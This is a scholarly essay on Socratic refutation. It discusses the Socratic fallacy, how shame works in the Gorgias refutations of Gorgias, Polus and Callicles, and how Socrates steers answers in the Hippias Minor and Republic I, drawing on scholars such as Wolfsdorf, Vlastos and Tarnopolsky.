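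According to the principle, someone who does not know what courage is cannot know whether any particular act is courageous. He also cannot know anything important about courage in general, such as whether it is noble. This second claim threatens the refutations directly, because Socrates uses the premise that courage is noble to test definitions of courage.

Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, argues that Socrates accepts both parts. Among his evidence are these passages:

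- In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates says that someone recently asked him how he could know which things are fine if he could not say what the fine is. (The questioner is really Socrates himself.)
- In the *Meno*, he says he cannot know whether virtue is teachable when he does not know what it is. Someone who had no idea who Meno was could not know whether Meno was handsome or rich.
- At the end of *Republic* I, he says that while he does not know what justice is, he can hardly know whether it is a virtue or whether a just man is happy.

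Brickhouse and Smith attribute a milder view to Socrates. They think he requires a definition only from someone who claims to judge such matters in general, as an expert would, so an ordinary person could still know a few clear cases. Wolfsdorf objects that in the *Hippias Major* Socrates had only been praising some parts of speeches and criticising others when he was asked what the fine is. Nothing suggests that these were difficult cases, yet he went away angry with himself for being unable to answer. He would have had little reason to be angry if he thought he knew that the passages he praised were fine.

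Benson's reading makes the problem less serious. To discover that Laches' beliefs are inconsistent, Socrates needs to know only what Laches believes and what follows from it, not whether the unskilled diver is courageous or whether courage is noble. By contrast, a constructivist who says Socrates *knows* his premises has to explain how he could know them without a definition.

But a constructivist need not say that. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that the supposed fallacy is an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge. As Wolfsdorf explains Prior's view, knowing something in Plato's sense requires being able to explain it, and in ethics the explanation must include a definition. The search for a definition can begin from mere beliefs. A botanist describing a new species may start with twenty plants that look alike, without knowing that any particular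 one belongs to it. She needs only reasonable confidence that some of them do. Once she finds what distinguishes the species, she can discard the plants that do not belong.

This is a good answer to Geach, though Socrates rarely does what it describes. Wolfsdorf examined 25 definitions in six dialogues and found that Socrates collects examples and asks what they have in common only once, in reply to Laches' first definition of courage. Usually he tests a definition against a general condition, such as that courage is noble. Prior's point can cover these conditions too, since Socrates may believe them without knowing them. Benson's advantage over the constructivist is therefore smaller than it first appears.

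Neither reading explains how Socrates could end up with knowledge. According to Benson, he hopes to learn from someone who already has it. But Socrates never finds such a person, and in the *Charmides* he says that only someone who knows about health can tell whether another person is really a doctor. If the same is true of virtue, he could not recognise the teacher he is looking for.

### Iron and adamant

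In the *Gorgias* (508e–509a), Socrates tells Callicles that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusions in place, unless Callicles or someone more enterprising can undo them. He then says he does not know how these things are. *Socrates' Avowals of Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf 2004) collects fourteen passages in which Socrates disclaims ethical knowledge. Two of them concern the claim he defends most forcefully, that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it.

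Socrates occasionally claims to know something about ethics. Other scholars have collected 32 passages that they read this way, though Wolfsdorf accepts only five or six. Scholars disagree about how these claims fit with his denials of knowledge. Brickhouse and Smith suggest that Socrates knows *that* certain things are so but not *how* they are so. C.D.C. Reeve and Paul Woodruff think he lacks expert knowledge but has some ordinary knowledge. Kraut thinks Socrates' view changes from one dialogue to another. Wolfsdorf rejects building one theory out of everything Socrates says, because Plato uses him for different purposes in different places.

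None of these explanations is needed for the passage in the *Gorgias*, since a person can be firmly convinced of something without claiming to know it. In the *Apology*, Socrates says he has strong evidence that death is a good thing, because his divine sign did not stop him from coming to court. But he ends his speech by saying that only the god knows whether he or the jurors will have the better lot. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates disclaims knowledge here because he cannot say what happens to people when they die. Similarly, Socrates tells Crito that arguing against his decision to stay in prison will be useless, then invites him to speak if he thinks he can achieve anything. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, Don Adams sees this as the attitude of someone who follows the weight of the evidence but expects that more may turn up.

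But if refutations do not supply the evidence, the non-constructivist still has to say what does. One of Benson's three answers is that Socrates has other ways of arguing. In the *Crito*, for instance, he imagines the laws of Athens making a speech against his escape. However, that speech rests on the principle that one must never do wrong, which Socrates and Crito agree on beforehand, so it can help Socrates apply the principle but gives him no reason to hold it.

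Benson's second answer is that Socrates may have gained confidence from many refutations, even though no single one proves anything. This is reasonable, but it concedes much of the constructivist's position, because refutations would then gradually support moral claims. The third answer is that Socrates emphasises his lack of moral knowledge, so he does not regard his convictions as proven, however he came by them. This makes the passage consistent, but it does not justify his talk of iron and adamant.

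### Recollection and hypothesis

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno fails to define virtue and then asks how Socrates will look for something when he does not know what it is, and how he will recognise it if he finds it. Socrates replies with the theory of recollection, which he tries to support by questioning one of Meno's slaves.

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then three, but those would give areas of sixteen and nine square feet instead of eight. After more questions, he sees that a square built on the diagonal of the first one has the right area. Socrates says he has told the boy nothing, and that the boy is recovering what his soul already knew.

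Even if this is so, when the boy believes that doubling the sides of a square will double its area, he can count the squares in the drawing and see which belief to give up. Polus has no comparable way to check whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it. The theory of recollection does not explain how a person can tell which of two conflicting beliefs he is remembering, and he may feel equally sure of both.

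Later in the *Meno*, Socrates uses another procedure, the method of hypothesis, to investigate whether virtue is teachable:

1. He finds a further claim that would settle the question: if virtue is knowledge, it is teachable.
2. He looks for something more basic to support the claim that virtue is knowledge. He starts from the hypothesis that virtue is good, and argues that health, wealth and even boldness benefit people only when they use them wisely.
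3. He checks what else would follow. If virtue were knowledge, there should be people who teach it and people who learn it, but he can find neither.

The second step suggests that virtue is knowledge, and the third suggests that it is not. Benson thinks the method gives people who don't know what virtue is a reasonable way to continue, but that its results remain provisional until they do know. The premise about teachers is no more secure than the claim it tests, because virtue may be teachable even if nobody has yet learned to teach it.

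In his reply, Wolfsdorf asks what would make any starting point secure. He suggests that Socrates may trust the claim that virtue is good because the claim is true by definition. If so, it is secure but not very informative, because someone can accept it without knowing whether loyalty to one's family is a virtue. Refutation can show a person what else he must believe if he keeps a value, but he still needs some other reason to accept or reject that value.

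### What to do about a conflict in one's values

The father who puts his children's happiness first but would disown a son for leaving the family business has to decide what to do if the son leaves. On the constructivist reading, he could learn the answer from the conversation. If he has better reason to put his children's happiness first than to insist on the business, he should conclude that disowning his son would be wrong. The questioner could properly press this conclusion on him, provided the better reason is real and not just the questioner's preference.

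On the non-constructivist reading, the father has learned that he is no expert on what he owes his family. He may need to give up one of his two statements or qualify both. He could use the method of hypothesis to ask what else he would have to accept if sons owe their fathers a career, such as whether a daughter would owe one too, or whether he owed one to his own father. He might realize from his answers that he cares more about being obeyed than about the business, or that he had promised his own father to keep it going.

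A person who has been refuted also has a reason to wait before acting. Near the end of the *Euthyphro*, Socrates says that Euthyphro would never have risked prosecuting his old father unless he clearly knew what piety was. The refutations have shown that Euthyphro lacks the knowledge that was supposed to justify the prosecution, though not that the prosecution is impious. Likewise, a father who discovers that he does not know what he owes his son should hesitate to disown him, since that would be hard to undo.

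But waiting is not always the cautious choice. If Euthyphro drops the case, a workman who died tied up in a ditch may never get justice. Someone has to judge which mistake would be worse, and that judgement depends on the values in dispute. Socrates can point out that Euthyphro's beliefs conflict without making that judgement, but when he urges Euthyphro to hesitate, he is giving moral advice and owes him a reason for it.

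## Shame in the refutations of Gorgias, Polus and Callicles

Both constructivists and non-constructivists usually assume that an answerer means what he says. In the *Gorgias*, however, Polus complains that Gorgias gave an answer he did not believe because he was ashamed to say what he thought, and Callicles later says the same about Polus. If they are right, Socrates' refutations fail by his own rule, because he derived the contradictions from statements that the answerers did not believe.

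Casini (2002), in *Skam och frispråkighet*, cites William Race's count of more than 75 occurrences of the Greek noun for shame and related words in the dialogue. The conversation also takes place before an audience. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric visiting Athens, has just given a display and offered to answer any question. When Socrates hints that he may be about to refute him, Gorgias suggests that the audience may have had enough. The listeners noisily show that they want more, and Callicles says he would be happy if it went on all day. Gorgias then says that it would be shameful to refuse, since he had challenged everyone to question him. Bieda (2015), in *Elenchos, intelectualismo y vergüenza en el Gorgias de Platón*, suspects that Gorgias saw the refutation coming and was looking for a way out.

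### Gorgias and the pupil who does not know justice

Gorgias has said that rhetoric persuades people about what is just and unjust. He has also said that a pupil may misuse it, as a trained boxer may hit his own father, and that people should then blame the pupil and not the teacher. Socrates asks about a pupil who arrives without knowing what justice is. Will Gorgias teach him, or will he only make him seem to know such things, and seem good when he is not? Gorgias says he supposes that the pupil will learn these things from him too (460a). Socrates then argues as follows:

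1. A man who has learned building is a builder, and a man who has learned music is a musician.
2. So a man who has learned what is just is just.
3. A just man never wishes to do wrong.
4. Every trained orator has learned what is just, either beforehand or from Gorgias.
5. So no trained orator ever wishes to do wrong, and none will misuse rhetoric.

Polus interrupts to say that Gorgias was ashamed not to admit that an orator knows what is just and would teach it. He asks who would ever deny this about himself, and he thinks it very bad taste to lead a discussion that way (461b–c). Charles Kahn took this complaint as Plato's signal about how to understand the refutation.

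Polus has some grounds for claiming that Gorgias agreed to teach his pupils justice out of shame. Socrates has remarked that some of the people in the house may want to become Gorgias's pupils. A teacher who told them that he produced clever speakers with no idea of right and wrong would have alarmed them, and probably their fathers too. In the *Meno*, Meno says that Gorgias never promises to teach virtue and laughs at the teachers who do.

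John Cooper thought that Polus was wrong. As Casini reports, Cooper pointed out that Socrates noticed the inconsistency before Gorgias said anything about teaching justice, and that Gorgias had already committed himself by making right and wrong the subject of rhetoric. That is a fair point about what Socrates noticed, but Gorgias could still have escaped by saying that an orator only needs to know what juries *think* is just. Paul Friedländer thought Gorgias didn't say this because he wanted to combine the power of rhetoric with traditional morality. If so, Gorgias may have meant his answer.

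Gorgias could also have avoided the contradiction without embarrassment by rejecting step 2, which is doubtful because a man can learn that fraud is unjust and go on committing it. Yet he accepts the step without argument, and Polus does not mention it in his complaint. So even if shame explains what Gorgias said about the pupil, it does not explain the whole contradiction.

### Polus and the more shameful thing

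Polus is much bolder than Gorgias. He describes a man who is caught plotting to become a tyrant, watches his wife and children suffer, and dies under torture. He asks whether this man is happier than one who succeeds and rules as he pleases. Socrates replies that both are wretched, but the successful tyrant is more so. Polus laughs, and Socrates remarks that laughing at a statement instead of disproving it is a new kind of refutation.

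The argument that follows (474c–475e) depends on the word *aischron*, "shameful", which is the opposite of *kalon* and can also mean "ugly". Plato has Polus agree to each step:

1. Suffering wrong is worse than doing it.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it (though Polus denies that it is therefore worse).
3. People call bodies, colours, shapes, sounds, laws and studies fine because these things are beneficial, or pleasant, or both.
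4. Shameful things are the opposite, so they are shameful because they are painful or bad.
5. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
6. So doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both.
7. People who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
8. So doing wrong is not more painful, and must be worse.

The last step contradicts the first. Socrates urges Polus to submit to the argument bravely, as he would to a doctor, and asks whether he would choose what is worse and more shameful. Polus says he would not, and he thinks nobody else would either, "by this argument at least".

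In "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967), Vlastos objected that a thing is always painful *to somebody*. The Dissoi Blogoi blog post *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) explains his reasoning. Socrates says that a fine body gives pleasure to the people who look at it. By the same standard, a shameful act gives pain to the people who see it, hear of it or think about it. But Socrates then asks about the pain of the wrongdoer and his victim. Vlastos thought he should have asked whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful for other people to contemplate. He thought that this question had no clear answer, and that Polus could plausibly have said "doing wrong", because most people feel resentment more easily and more strongly than pity.

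Suppose a guardian steals an orphan's inheritance and lives well on it. The orphan is in more pain than the guardian, but the neighbours may be more upset by the guardian's comfort than by the orphan's poverty. Polus could then say that stealing is more shameful than being robbed because it is more painful for others to hear about, and still deny that the guardian is worse off than the orphan.

Vlastos called Socrates' victory "hollow". According to Dissoi Blogoi's *challenge reiterated* (2005), he meant that Socrates had defeated Polus but not his view. In another post, Dissoi Blogoi (2005) answers Vlastos by denying that the argument depends on using a word in two senses. One might defend the argument by saying that Polus accepts steps 4 and 5 without mentioning spectators, so Socrates may hold him to pain of any kind. But then step 7 would have to rule out all pain, including the spectators',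 and it does not.

"Worse" raises the same question, since a thing is often worse for one person than for another. Laws are fine because they benefit a city. Wrongdoing might likewise be more shameful because it does more harm to the city, and Polus could grant this while still thinking that the wrongdoer had done very well for himself.

Socrates' next argument, about punishment, has a similar weakness. Polus agrees that just punishment is fine and that fine things are pleasant or beneficial. Socrates concludes that just punishment benefits the man who is punished by curing his soul. But executing a murderer might be fine because it protects his neighbours, even if it does the murderer no good.

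If Vlastos is right, Socrates has not shown that Polus's beliefs are inconsistent, and both sides in the dispute about the elenchus expect a successful refutation to show at least that.

### Callicles on nature and convention

Callicles' objection differs from Vlastos's. He thinks Polus should never have granted step 2, that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and did so only because he was ashamed to say what he thought (482c–e). He also accuses Socrates of a trick that exploits the difference between nature and convention, which Callicles says are usually opposed. He says that when someone speaks in terms of convention, Socrates asks the next question in terms of nature, and vice versa. In Callicles' view, doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, because the weak majority make the laws and distribute praise and blame so as to frighten the strong. He holds that by nature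 whatever is worse is more shameful, and that suffering wrong is worse.

Roberts argues in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias* that if step 2 is about what is shameful by convention and step 5 is about what is shameful by nature, step 6 does not follow. Polus could then accept all the premises and keep his opinion. But Roberts agrees with James Doyle that Callicles reads too much into Polus's answer. Polus shows no sign of having thought about nature and convention, and Callicles brings in the distinction himself to explain what went wrong.

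Callicles' two complaints are also hard to reconcile. If Polus was only reporting what people conventionally call shameful, he told the truth and Socrates misunderstood him. If Polus was ashamed to say what he thought, Socrates understood his answer, but it was false. Both complaints can be right only if Polus also believed that doing wrong is not shameful by nature and kept this to himself.

Callicles believes that the stronger are by nature better, and Socrates tries to answer him directly. He points out that the many are stronger than any one man, so their rules must be fine by nature, and the many think it more shameful to do wrong than to suffer it. He warns Callicles not to be bashful about replying. Callicles guardedly agrees that most people think so, then protests that he never meant a pack of slaves to count as superior just because they had strong bodies. Roberts considers Socrates'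 direct answer a failure and argues that he replies indirectly in the rest of the conversation, by attacking the ideas about self-control and the good life behind Callicles' criticism.

### The itch, the catamite and the coward

Callicles says, "quite frankly", that a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. He thinks most people cannot do this and hide their weakness by calling it disgraceful. Socrates compares such a man to someone with leaky jars who must keep filling them day and night. Callicles is not persuaded, and replies that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone.

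Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch, who can scratch it as much as he likes, lives happily. Callicles calls him a mob orator but says yes. Socrates asks whether it matters which part of the body itches. Athenians despised catamites, men who took the passive role in sex with other men, and Socrates finally asks whether their life is not shameful and wretched (494e). Callicles asks Socrates whether he is not ashamed to bring up such things. Socrates presses him to say whether any pleasures are bad. Callicles answers that pleasure and good are the same, saying that he would otherwise contradict himself. Socrates complains that this answer is insincere.

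Socrates then gives two arguments against hedonism. In the first, he says that a person cannot do well and badly at the same time, but that a thirsty man who is drinking feels pain and pleasure together, and both stop together. He concludes that pleasure is not the same as doing well. Callicles says he cannot follow these subtleties. Gorgias tells him to answer for the listeners' sake, and adds that Callicles' own credit is not at stake.

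The second argument is about cowards:

1. Good people are good because good things are present in them.
2. If pleasure is the good, anyone who feels pleasure is good for as long as he feels it.
3. When an enemy retreats, cowards feel about as much pleasure as brave men, or perhaps more.
4. So cowards are then about as good as brave men, or perhaps better.

Callicles could have objected to the first premise. Having good things makes a man well off, but a coward who inherits a fortune does not become a good man. Instead, Callicles gives up his thesis while denying that he ever held it. He says that Socrates takes childish delight in seizing on any concession, even one made as a joke, and that of course Callicles himself, like everybody else, thinks some pleasures are better than others (499b).

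From then on Callicles answers without conviction. At 501c he says he is agreeing to finish the argument and to please Gorgias. A little later he tells Socrates to answer his own questions. Gorgias says the company would like to hear the rest, so Socrates continues, playing both parts. Callicles never says that Socrates has persuaded him.

### Does shame hide a belief or bring it out?

Futter (2009), in *Shame as a Tool for Persuasion in Plato's Gorgias*, calls the accusation against Socrates one of "foul play". If shame tends to make people say things they do not believe, Socrates cannot be improving them by argument, because the beliefs he refutes are not theirs. Bieda accepts that Gorgias and Polus answered against their real opinions, and thinks they did so because they assumed their audience would disagree with them. He does not think this counts against Socrates' doctrine that people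 always do what they think best for themselves. Someone answering in public considers how he will look as well as whether his answer is true, and may judge it better for himself to save face.

Richard McKim argued for nearly the opposite view in "Shame and Truth in Plato's *Gorgias*" (1988). According to Casini, McKim thinks Socrates is trying to make people see that they already believe, deep down, that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, rather than trying to prove it to them. He does this mainly by making them ashamed of saying otherwise. McKim's Socrates assumes that a man is ashamed to say something because he really thinks it false, whereas Callicles assumes that the man really believes it.

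McKim's best evidence comes from Callicles, who boasts about his frankness but is the least sincere of the three because he is afraid of losing the argument. His theory commits him to saying that the catamite is happy, but his outburst suggests that he finds the catamite's life shameful. R. B. Rutherford and Kahn also take his distaste as a sign that he is not a consistent hedonist and has not freed himself from conventional morality.

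But this is a strange example to rest the case on. Callicles grew up among people who despised catamites, and his disgust may show only that he had picked up their prejudice. Many modern readers will think he should have calmly said yes. He may still learn something true about his values from his disgust, though on reflection he might decide to get rid of it. His disgust does not show that he secretly agrees with Socrates about injustice, which is a different subject.

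Jessica Moss's "Shame, Pleasure, and the Divided Soul" (2005) defends Socrates. As Futter summarises her argument, Socrates does shame people into agreement instead of reasoning with them, but this is legitimate because shame works as a moral sense and puts a person in touch with his deep convictions. Moss adds that shame can sometimes persuade people where reason cannot, because it can dislodge moral beliefs that they hold intuitively. This could help with Polus, who is attracted to the tyrant's life because it looks pleasant. An argument that this life is bad for the tyrant may not make it look less pleasant.

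Futter rejects each of these points. According to Bieda, Futter's main reply is that shame and pleasure themselves involve judgements, so Moss separates them too sharply from reason. If that is right, a man who feels ashamed can ask whether his shame is justified, as with any other judgement. Moss may well be right that shame can remove beliefs when reasons cannot, but a manipulator would want to produce exactly such a feeling. Whether Socrates' appeal to shame is manipulation therefore depends on whether the person can afterwards say what he was ashamed of and still think he was right to be ashamed.

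### Flattering and respectful shame

The political theorist Christina Tarnopolsky thinks that the feeling of shame matters less than what people do about it. In *The Pedagogies of Shame* (2008), she argues that in all three refutations the answerer painfully recognises, under another person's gaze, that he falls short in some way. Polus then claims to be confused and Callicles tries to hide, but Gorgias keeps rejoining the conversation, either to learn more about rhetoric or to object to Callicles' evasions.

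Tarnopolsky distinguishes "flattering" shame from "respectful" shame. A speaker with flattering shame is so afraid of the pain of shame that he tells his listeners only what they like to hear, so they never learn anything unpleasant about themselves or him. On this account, an orator who praises the Athenians to their faces is acting from flattering shame, even though nobody in the assembly is visibly ashamed. Respectful shame is a willingness to let others criticise one's ideals, which may lead a person to change the ideal or himself.

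Tarnopolsky's book *Prudes, Perverts, and Tyrants* (2010) goes through the refutations in more detail. According to Christopher Moore's review, she holds that Gorgias said something he did not believe in order to protect his reputation, but benefited from the experience, whereas Polus revealed his most deeply held beliefs. Callicles was ashamed to say that the catamite lives well but just as ashamed to lose to Socrates, so he would not concede. He conceded when Socrates brought up cowards, because he honours brave warriors and political leaders.

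Moore objects that Tarnopolsky has not shown that Gorgias benefited because of shame, or even that he was insincere. Moore thinks she has shown only that people's character determines how useful they find a conversation with Socrates. He also mentions Doyle's view that Gorgias does not really know what he thinks about teaching justice, and so is neither sincere nor insincere.

This criticism seems right. Gorgias may have gone on listening out of curiosity, or because he enjoyed watching someone else being refuted. To show that shame did him good, one would need to know how he would have behaved if Socrates had refuted him without embarrassing him.

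Tarnopolsky also argues that Plato came to think refutation was too harsh and too weak, and preferred to shame people by giving them an attractive picture of a better life. Moore disagrees, and points out that many people in the dialogues beg Socrates to talk with them again. The conversation with Callicles is not good evidence for Tarnopolsky's view either. Socrates gives him a picture of this kind in the image of the leaky jars, and it has no effect on him, but the argument about cowards makes him abandon his thesis.

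*Shame in the Gorgias* (2024) distinguishes levels of shame instead of kinds. Shame can be sensitivity to other people's opinions, a sign of the values a person is committed to, or a step towards understanding what is really good. In this account, the levels sometimes overlap, which makes individual cases hard to judge. A man may blush both because his friends are watching and because he has said something he himself despises. Işık (2026), in *İnsan Utanır!*, also argues that shame helps the people Socrates questions to recognise contradictions and correct themselves.

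### Ridicule

Socrates also ridicules people. Levy (2013), in *Socrates vs. Callicles*, points out that the Greek word for "ridiculous", *katagelastos*, occurs eight times in the *Gorgias*, always in the exchange with Callicles. Callicles uses it four times in his long speech against grown men who still spend their time on philosophy. Socrates uses it four times later and eventually turns it against Callicles. He gets him to agree that it would be ridiculous to apply for the post of public doctor without ever having cured anybody. He then asks Callicles, who is starting a political career, whether he has ever made a single citizen better. Callicles does not answer, and when pressed says only that Socrates loves to win.

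Levy argues that this ridicule is part of the examination. If Socrates had wanted only to point out an inconsistency, he could have whispered it to Callicles. Instead he used the pressure of the audience, because he wanted Callicles to feel ashamed and to change. Levy thinks Kahn and McKim focus mostly on how Socrates makes a *thesis* look shameful, whereas his own interest is in how Socrates shames the person who holds it.

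Levy is probably right about what Socrates is doing, but the comparison with the doctor would work just as well without the ridicule. Callicles could think it over alone and conclude that he should find out whether he can improve anyone before he tries to govern a city. Calling him ridiculous puts more pressure on him but gives him no further reason to agree. The ridicule is also awkward for Socrates, who objected when Polus laughed at him. He could reply that Polus laughed *instead of* arguing, while he argues first. That difference is real, but people who are laughing at Callicles may not be checking the argument very carefully.

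### Telling a value from fear of the audience

When Polus says that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, he could be revealing a value or playing to the audience. We would expect the same answer from a man who cares about justice and from a man who fears what people will think. An answer helps us decide between these explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other does, so we learn very little from this answer alone and have to look at its context.

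Polus does not seem timid. In front of the same company he has praised a murderer's happiness and claimed that everyone envies a tyrant. But he believes that the company agrees with him, and tells Socrates to ask them. An Athenian might cheerfully admit that he envied tyrants and still not dare to call tyranny honourable. Yet Polus immediately says, without any sign of discomfort, that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. It is only at the end, when he has to say which of the two he would choose, that Socrates tells him not to shrink from answering. Plato shows him as reluctant to accept the conclusion, but not to make the admission that Callicles blames for his defeat.

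Polus also could have taken the admission back. When he calls one of its consequences extraordinary, Socrates tells him that he must either reject what they agreed earlier or accept the consequence (480e), and Polus accepts it. He might have been too embarrassed to retract the admission in public, but the simpler explanation is that he thought wrongdoing was shameful and had never asked himself why.

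Gorgias is more likely to have answered out of fear of the audience. Possible pupils were present, he knew that people would be indignant if he refused to teach justice, and in the *Meno* he is known for laughing at teachers who promise to teach such things.

Callicles' pride affects him in the opposite way to the other two. He defends the shocking theory that pleasure and good are the same, which he may already doubt, and admits that he does so to avoid contradicting himself. So an audience can push people towards conventional answers, but it can also make someone cling to an unconventional one because he has defended it in public and does not want to be seen to lose.

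Callicles' retreat over the cowards is the best evidence in the dialogue that someone can hold a deeper value that conflicts with his theory. Long before Socrates mentions cowards, Callicles says that the superior men are those who are wise and manly in public affairs and do not falter through softness of soul (491b). He says this during a defiant attack on ordinary morality, without being asked about pleasure. When he later sees that his hedonism puts cowards on a level with such men, he can see for himself a reason to give it up. An Athenian crowd would also have jeered at anyone who ranked cowards with the brave, so fear may have played some part, but retreating was embarrassing too, since he had to pretend that he had been joking.

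However, this brings out Callicles' own admiration for strong and courageous men. It does not show that he believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it, as McKim thinks everyone does deep down. Callicles could give up hedonism, go on admiring courage, and still think that a brave man should take whatever he can get.

The most direct way to test whether someone changed his answer out of embarrassment would be to ask the same questions again in private. If the father who said he would disown his son takes it back while his friends are listening, someone he trusts could ask him about it at home the next day and make it clear that he is free to change his mind again. If he still thinks it would be wrong to disown his son, he probably didn't take it back just because he was embarrassed.

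## How the questioner controls where the argument goes

Someone who feels no shame in front of an audience can still agree to things he does not believe, because Socrates chooses the questions. Adeimantus makes this complaint in the sixth book of the *Republic* (487b–c). He says that people who hear Socrates argue think each question leads them a little astray because they have so little practice at question and answer. The small errors add up until they contradict what they first said. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert gradually shuts in until they have no move left. They cannot answer Socrates, but they do not think this makes his conclusion any truer.

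Polus complained that Gorgias had said something he did not believe, but the people Adeimantus describes seem to believe each answer as they give it, and only the conclusion strikes them as false. His example is a man who cannot fault Socrates' argument in favour of philosophers, but can see that most people who stay in philosophy too long become cranks or are useless to their cities. Socrates agrees that this happens, and explains it with a comparison instead of more questions.

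### Choosing the questions

Socrates often decides what a conversation will be about. In the *Laches*, two fathers want to know how to train their sons, and they ask about lessons in fighting in armour. As Brown describes it, Socrates argues that they need an expert in the virtue the training is supposed to produce, which leads to the question of what courage is. The fathers may have been glad of the change. Laches first describes how courageous soldiers behave, but Socrates soon turns him towards the state of their souls. Brown finds the same two shifts in many of the dialogues.

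Socrates also decides which premises to ask for. Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926) shows him questioning Hippias, a travelling teacher who says he has never met anyone better than himself at anything. Hippias holds that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus false, and that a truthful man and a false man are complete opposites. Socrates argues as follows:

1. False people have the power to deceive, and they know what they are doing.
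2. A man who lacks the power to say false things is not a false man.
3. Hippias is excellent at arithmetic, so he has the most power to give a true answer to "What is three times seven hundred?" He also has the most power to give a false one, since an ignorant man who tried to lie might hit on the truth by accident.
4. So the same man is both truthful and false about arithmetic.
5. The same is true of geometry, astronomy and every other skill, so Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

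The first three steps are easy to grant. But step 4 requires that anyone able to lie is a liar, and step 2 established only that a liar must be able to lie. If Socrates had asked whether a man who could lie about sums, but never does, is a false man, Hippias would surely have said no, and the argument would have stopped there. Instead, Socrates challenges him to find any skill in which the truthful man and the false man are different people. Hippias says he cannot, at least not offhand.

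Socrates often wants just a "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for qualifications. He makes fun of this in the *Theaetetus*, where he imagines a questioner who covers one of your eyes and asks whether you can see his cloak with that eye. You say you can't, but that you can see it with the other. The questioner concludes that you both see and do not see the same thing. When you try to explain in what way, he replies that he did not ask you that.

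A little later in Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Fowler, 1921), Socrates speaks for Protagoras, who has died, and has him complain about another question, in which Socrates asked a boy whether someone can remember a thing and at the same time not know it. The boy was frightened and said no because he could not foresee how Socrates would use his answer. Socrates then used it to make Protagoras look foolish.

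### Crafts and words with two senses

In the first book of the *Republic*, Polemarchus says that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats justice as a skill and asks what it is useful for, as one might ask about medicine. Polemarchus suggests partnerships involving money. Socrates replies that someone buying a horse wants a partner who knows about horses, and someone buying a ship wants a shipwright, so justice seems useful only when the money is in storage. He adds that whoever is good at guarding against a disease is also good at secretly causing it, and that a good guard of an army is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. If the just man is good at guarding money, he must be good at stealing it too. Polemarchus says that he no longer knows what he meant.

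Socrates leads Polemarchus to the conclusion that the just man is a kind of thief by comparing justice to a craft. A craft gives a person an ability, which he can use well or badly. If justice includes a settled unwillingness to steal, it is more than an ability, and Polemarchus could have said so.

The next argument (335b–d) depends on the word "harm". Polemarchus agrees that harming horses makes them worse horses, and that harming people likewise makes them worse people, which means less just. Socrates argues that a just man cannot use justice to make people unjust, just as a musician cannot use music to make people unmusical, and concludes that a just man harms nobody. But the Greek verb, like the English one, covers both injuring someone and making him worse. An enemy who loses his ship is harmed in the first sense, but may be no less just than before. Polemarchus accepts the conclusion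 and offers to join Socrates in fighting anyone who disagrees. Many readers will think his new opinion better than his old one, but he might have rejected the argument that led him to it if he had noticed the two senses.

Callicles says that Socrates plays such tricks deliberately. At *Gorgias* 483a he complains that when Polus was speaking of what is shameful by convention, Socrates pursued the argument as if Polus meant what is shameful by nature. Roberts points out that Socrates had just accused Callicles of pandering to the people of Athens, and that Callicles returns the insult by calling him a mob orator. However, an ambiguous word can mislead an answerer even if neither person has noticed the ambiguity, so Socrates could have misled Polemarchus while being sincere.

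### Refusing long speeches

An answerer who suspects that a question is misleading may want to explain himself at length, and Socrates usually tries to prevent this. In the *Gorgias*, Polus asks whether he may not say as much as he likes. Socrates replies that it would be hard on Polus to lose his freedom of speech in Athens, of all places, but just as hard on himself if he could not walk away from a long speech. In the *Protagoras* he gets up to leave, claiming that his memory is too poor for long answers, though he later gives a long speech of his own about a poem.

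Hippias says that Socrates always picks out the most difficult part of an argument and sticks to it in detail instead of discussing the whole subject. He offers to prove from ample evidence that Homer made Achilles the better man, and proposes that Socrates then give an opposing speech so the company can judge between them. Socrates refuses, saying that a long speech could not cure his ignorance because he would be unable to follow it (373a).

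Socrates has a reasonable case for short answers. They let both people check each step, while a fluent speaker can easily hide a gap in a long one. But short answers also stop Hippias from bringing in evidence that Socrates has not asked about, so they favour whoever chooses the questions.

### A conclusion that neither man believes

Later in the *Hippias Minor*, Hippias says Achilles spoke falsely without meaning to, whereas Odysseus lied on purpose. Socrates replies that Odysseus must then be the better man. Hippias protests that people who do wrong voluntarily cannot be better than those who do it involuntarily, and points out that the laws treat voluntary wrongdoers much more severely. Socrates says he disagrees at the moment, though he sometimes thinks the opposite. He compares his present opinion to an attack of illness and blames it on their previous argument.

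Socrates then begins a new series of questions. Hippias agrees that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who cannot help it. He says the same of a wrestler who lets himself fall and a voice that sings out of tune on purpose. He would rather have feet that limp voluntarily than involuntarily, and he gives similar answers about eyes, rudders, horses, and the minds of archers, doctors and slaves. Finally, Socrates asks whether our own minds will be better if they do wrong voluntarily or involuntarily.

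By this time Hippias has given about forty answers without objecting. Three times he has tried to limit what he was granting, with phrases such as "in running" and "in the case of archery", but Socrates did not take up these limits. Hippias then says that it would be terrible if voluntary wrongdoers were better. Socrates answers that, from what has been said, they appear to be, and Hippias replies that they do not appear so to him.

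Socrates tries once more. Hippias grants that justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both, and that the more powerful and wiser soul is therefore more just. They have also agreed that when this soul does wrong, it does so voluntarily, while a bad soul does wrong involuntarily. It follows that anyone who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man (376b). Hippias says he cannot agree. Socrates says he cannot agree with himself either, but that the conclusion seems to follow from the argument.

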